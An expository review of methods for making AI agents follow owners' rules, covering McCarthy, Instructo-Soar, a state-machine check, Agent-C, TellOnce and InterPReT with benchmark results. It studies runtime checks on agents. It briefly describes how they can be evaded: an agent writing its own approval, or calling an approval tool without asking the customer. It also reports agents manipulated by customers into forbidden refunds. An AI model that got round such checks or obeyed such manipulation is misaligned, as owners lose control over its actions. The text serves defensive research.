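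McCarthy considered nerve nets, as neural networks were once called, but saw that a small change in behaviour that is easy to state in words might not correspond to any simple change in the network. Engineers who edit models still face this problem. They can find a key in the network for the Space Needle but not for "put anything on the stove".

McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, studied how easily people can modify a set of facts to include something new without starting over. McCarthy describes changing an existing formula to fit a new fact as "education by brain surgery". The main example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The usual program describes each situation by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, so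 the puzzle starts at 331. A person can add a sentence to the puzzle saying that there is one oar on each bank and that the boat needs both oars to carry two people. But the program has no way to represent an oar, so a programmer has to redesign it.

*A Lot of Concepts*, a page on McCarthy's Stanford website, argues that a program needs more than a set of weights to learn many important concepts. Language models weaken this argument, because they can take in a new fact from one sentence in the prompt. But a language model can repeat a rule correctly and then break it, whereas McCarthy's advice taker would have acted on whatever it deduced from the rule.

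*Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, an agent that learned from instructions in ordinary English. It controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. When the instructor told it to do something unfamiliar, such as push a button, it asked how and learned the procedure after being given the steps once. It also accepted instructions for situations that had not arisen yet ("If the light is off then turn it on"), as well as prohibitions. When told "Never grasp red blocks", it asked why, and the instructor answered that red blocks are explosive.

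Reasons matter for this agent because it generalizes by explaining its instructions. It simulates the instructed step to predict the result, and keeps only the features of the situation that affect that result. In one of Huffman and Laird's examples, an instructor has an agent hold a door open with a red block. The agent should learn to use any object it can pick up that weighs more than, say, five pounds, whatever its colour. Behaviour cloning from one such demonstration would not reveal whether the colour or the weight mattered.

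The agent could do this because its designers had built in the basic actions, many of their effects, and properties such as colour and size. It also had complete, error-free perception. "Red", "block" and "grasp" were therefore separate items that a new rule could refer to. Huffman and Laird rejected neural networks as the top level of such an agent because a network's operations don't correspond to the objects and actions an instructor talks about. However, the instructor could not interrupt the agent, and the agent could fill gaps in its knowledge but not correct mistakes. The work therefore doesn't show that an owner could withdraw a rule.

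### A check that ends on Friday

Most modern systems keep the learned policy and represent only the rules symbolically. The simplest check is a state machine with a few states, where each event either leaves the machine in its current state or moves it to another. Before running the agent's action, the software looks up whether the current state allows it.

Suppose an owner tells an email agent on Monday, "Delete nothing until I confirm, and this ends on Friday." Two states are enough.

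| State | The agent proposes a deletion | The owner confirms | Friday begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Block it and stay locked | Move to open | Move to open |
| Open | Allow it and stay open | Stay open | Stay open |

In the temporal logic used for reinforcement learning earlier, this is

$$\neg\,\text{delete} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{confirmed} \lor \text{Friday})$$

The machine starts in the locked state. If the agent tries to delete an email on Tuesday, the software blocks it. If the owner writes "keep going" on Wednesday, the machine stays locked, because that isn't a confirmation. At midnight on Thursday the clock moves the machine to the open state, which ends the rule.

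Ending the rule therefore takes a single state transition, and nobody has to restore the old policy because the network never changed. Compacting the conversation can't remove the rule, since the state is stored outside it. But the conversation may still contain the blocked attempts, and these might lead the agent to keep avoiding deletions, so the software should notify the agent when the rule ends.

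Whoever writes the table must also decide what the owner meant. If each deletion needs its own confirmation, the machine needs a third state that allows one deletion and then locks again. "Ends on Friday" could mean the start or the end of that day. The confirmation must come from the owner's account, because an agent that can write its own approval can unlock the machine.

### Enforcing the order of actions

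Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a more general check called Agent-C. It works on tool calls, the structured commands through which a language-model agent looks up records or issues refunds. Rules can require one call before or after another, and can refer to earlier results and to the current contents of a database. For example, a shop's agent must identify a customer before it opens an order:

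$$\forall t\;\big(\text{open order at } t \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t :\ \text{identify customer at } t'\big)$$

The full rule also requires the order to belong to that customer. The email rule has the same form. If today is before Friday, a confirmation must come before any deletion.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls. A solver, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then tests whether any continuation of that record would satisfy the rules. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, Agent-C gives the agent an error message instead of running a call.

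Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record so far complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C releases. This guarantee is strong for prohibitions but weaker for requirements. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the agent then tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C can report an error but can't make the agent close it.

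The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a language model played the customer. The table gives percentages, and a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Tasks and model | Followed policy, no check | Followed policy, Agent-C | Completed, no check | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
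| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

In another 17 retail scenarios, the customer tried to get the agent to break the policy, for example by sending a refund to a different account. Without a check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden goal in 5 of them. With Agent-C, no model did so in any scenario. Qwen3-32B took about 44% longer on ordinary tasks with the check, averaging 480 seconds instead of 333.

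These models date from 2025, and newer ones might break fewer rules unaided. The guarantee depends on the formulas and the events they refer to, not on how well the model follows rules. Where the policy required a customer's approval, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records the approval. An agent that called this tool without asking the customer would satisfy the formula and break the policy. The experiments also don't test rules that expire, because the policies applied at all times.

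### Which corrections should last

Agent-C enforces rules that someone has already written down. After finding that coding agents often broke rules in their prompts, Zhou and colleagues developed TellOnce, which gets its rules from a user's corrections. A language model checks each message for a lasting correction and uses the recent conversation to work out what the correction refers to. The model must support any new rule with the user's exact words.

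TellOnce stores each rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions. It stores "In this project, do not add new dependencies" as a rule for that project only, but doesn't store "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" because that constraint is temporary. If the user has asked for short answers, "be detailed this time" doesn't change the stored rule, but "from now on, be more detailed" does. TellOnce attaches each new exception to the rule it modifies, and removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. The extractor in the ConPACT experiments, by contrast, had no way to remove a rule.

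Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions. TellOnce rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task and stored 113 of the 120 that should last. It correctly postponed a decision on the other 24, which didn't make clear when the rule should apply. Revising rules was harder. In 16 cases from real correction logs, it chose the right kind of update 15 times, but also picked the right existing rule in only 13 of those.

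TellOnce can handle a temporary exception such as "be detailed this time" because the agent's instructions give the user's current request priority over stored rules. The holiday instruction is harder because the owner gives it on Monday and the robot needs it on Thursday and Friday, perhaps in different conversations. It lasts too long to leave in one conversation but should not be stored as a lasting rule, so it needs a stored record with an end condition, like the operator overrides in *Structured Authority Injection* or the email machine above.

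TellOnce then tries to turn each lasting rule into a check. A short program can enforce a word limit, but most rules need a language model to judge whether the agent complied. To test the check, TellOnce writes three to nine examples in which the agent obeys the rule, breaks it or does something the rule doesn't cover. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce activates the check only if these labels match the intended answers and the check gets every example right. If no check passes, a clear rule remains as written guidance, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.

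While the agent works, these checks can block an action before it happens, comment on a file afterwards or send a reply back for revision. The agent gets at most three revision requests per user message and can appeal a judgment.

In Zhou and colleagues' test of the whole system, simulated users corrected agents on some tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. They used ClawArena, in which an agent works with a changing set of files, and travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem was the best of the other memory systems tested.

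| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | Relevant rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

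The last two columns use the same stored rules, so the difference between them comes from the checks and revisions. That difference was about 15 or 16 percentage points for each model on ClawArena but less than 3 on MemoryArena, where nearly all the benefit came from learning clear rules and putting the relevant ones in the prompt. Task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative, so the rules interfered little with the work.

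With TellOnce, Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke at least one preference on 68.8% of ClawArena questions. TellOnce can't check every rule, and asking for revisions has limited effect. The last round of repairs reduced Haiku's rate only from 74.0% to 68.8%. GPT-6 Luna did the learning and checking for all three agents, so Haiku's higher rate probably reflects mainly how it responded to the rules and revision requests. TellOnce eventually delivers a reply even if the reply still breaks a rule, whereas Agent-C can refuse to run a forbidden call.

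### Writing an instruction into the policy

Agent-C and TellOnce add a check to an existing policy. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) instead replaces the neural network with a short program that people can read. A language model writes the program from the user's instructions, and training on the user's demonstrations sets the program's numerical parameters.

For example, a program for keeping a steady speed might subtract the current speed from a desired speed and press the accelerator in proportion to the difference. The instructions determine which quantities the program uses and how it combines them, while training on the demonstrations sets the desired speed and how hard to press for a given difference. If the user adds or removes an instruction, the language model rewrites the program and training sets the numbers again.

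In a study with 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience of developing AI, half used InterPReT to teach a car to drive in a racing game. The other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Both groups' cars drove about equally well on the training track under normal conditions, but the InterPReT group used about 44% less demonstration data. Its cars were also faster on new tracks, from unusual starting positions, and when the researchers added random errors to the controls.

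Both the instructions and the program affected how well the cars did. When Zhu and colleagues had the language model write a program without the instructions, the cars did worse in every condition.

This is good evidence that instructions can help a policy generalize from few demonstrations, but weaker evidence that the policy will obey a rule. One participant wrote "never leave the road", and the language model added a quantity measuring how far the car was off the road. Training then set how strongly the car responded to that quantity, based only on what matched the demonstrations. If a person regularly drove off the road in their demonstrations, training could make the response very weak. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues say that the system can't follow "go faster than my demonstrations". An owner who wants bags kept off the stove would have the same problem if their recordings show bags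 being put there.

### Translating the sentence

Each of these systems, like the policies that follow formulas, depends on a correct translation of the owner's sentence. The small model that rewrote negated instructions for π0.5 sometimes left out the exclusion.

Larger models do better. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into formulas. Claude's formulas included some unnecessary conditions, but with Qwen3-8B as the agent, they gave the same results as the researchers' own (100% compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed). This is encouraging but covers only one carefully written policy. On TellOnce's 192 instructions, which were closer to what people say, the language model got the decision, scope and timing all right in 175 (91%).

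Test examples like those in TellOnce could help an owner check whether a rule has been translated correctly into a formula. Most people can judge an example, such as a bag being blocked on the hob but allowed on the oven door, more easily than the formula itself.

### Recognizing what the rule mentions

A check can enforce a rule only if it can detect the events and objects the rule is about. Detection is easiest with software agents, whose tool calls have names and arguments. Even then, a check that covers only the "delete email" tool would miss emails deleted through a command line.

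Many rules also can't be checked from any single event. Of the 31 rules Zhou and colleagues used to test their compiler, 19 could not be judged reliably from the available evidence. TellOnce correctly declined to write checks for all 19 and produced fully validated checks for 8 of the other 12. When a check lacks evidence during a task, it returns "unknown" and doesn't block the agent.

Rule checks are much harder to build for a home robot, which would have to identify the stove and the bag from camera images. Instructo-Soar had perfect perception, and InterPReT received the car's speed and the road's position directly from the game. A check needs to recognize only what its rule mentions, which is a smaller task than controlling the whole robot, and sensors near the stove could help. But none of these systems was tested with a check that relies on a camera, and Agent-C's proof would not cover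 a bag that the camera failed to detect.

### After the check blocks an action

An agent may have nothing else to try when its action is blocked. In Kamath and colleagues' retail tasks, DynaGuard, a different check that uses a language model as the judge, raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 37.7% to 77.1%. But the agent completed only 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 25.5% without a check. Agent-C raised completion on the same tasks, so blocking doesn't have to prevent an agent from completing its work. The agent usually has an alternative in these tasks, such as identifying the customer first or handing the case to a person.

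For a robot, generating another action helps only if the policy sometimes chooses a permitted one. If it does so with probability *q*, and its attempts are independent, the chance of finding a permitted action in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65% when *q* = 0.1 and about 1% when *q* = 0.001. A policy that always chooses the same movement in the same situation would never find an alternative.

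A check that acts only once the robot reaches the stove may also be too late. A better design would also give the rule to the component that chooses the next command, so that the check is needed only when that component makes a mistake.
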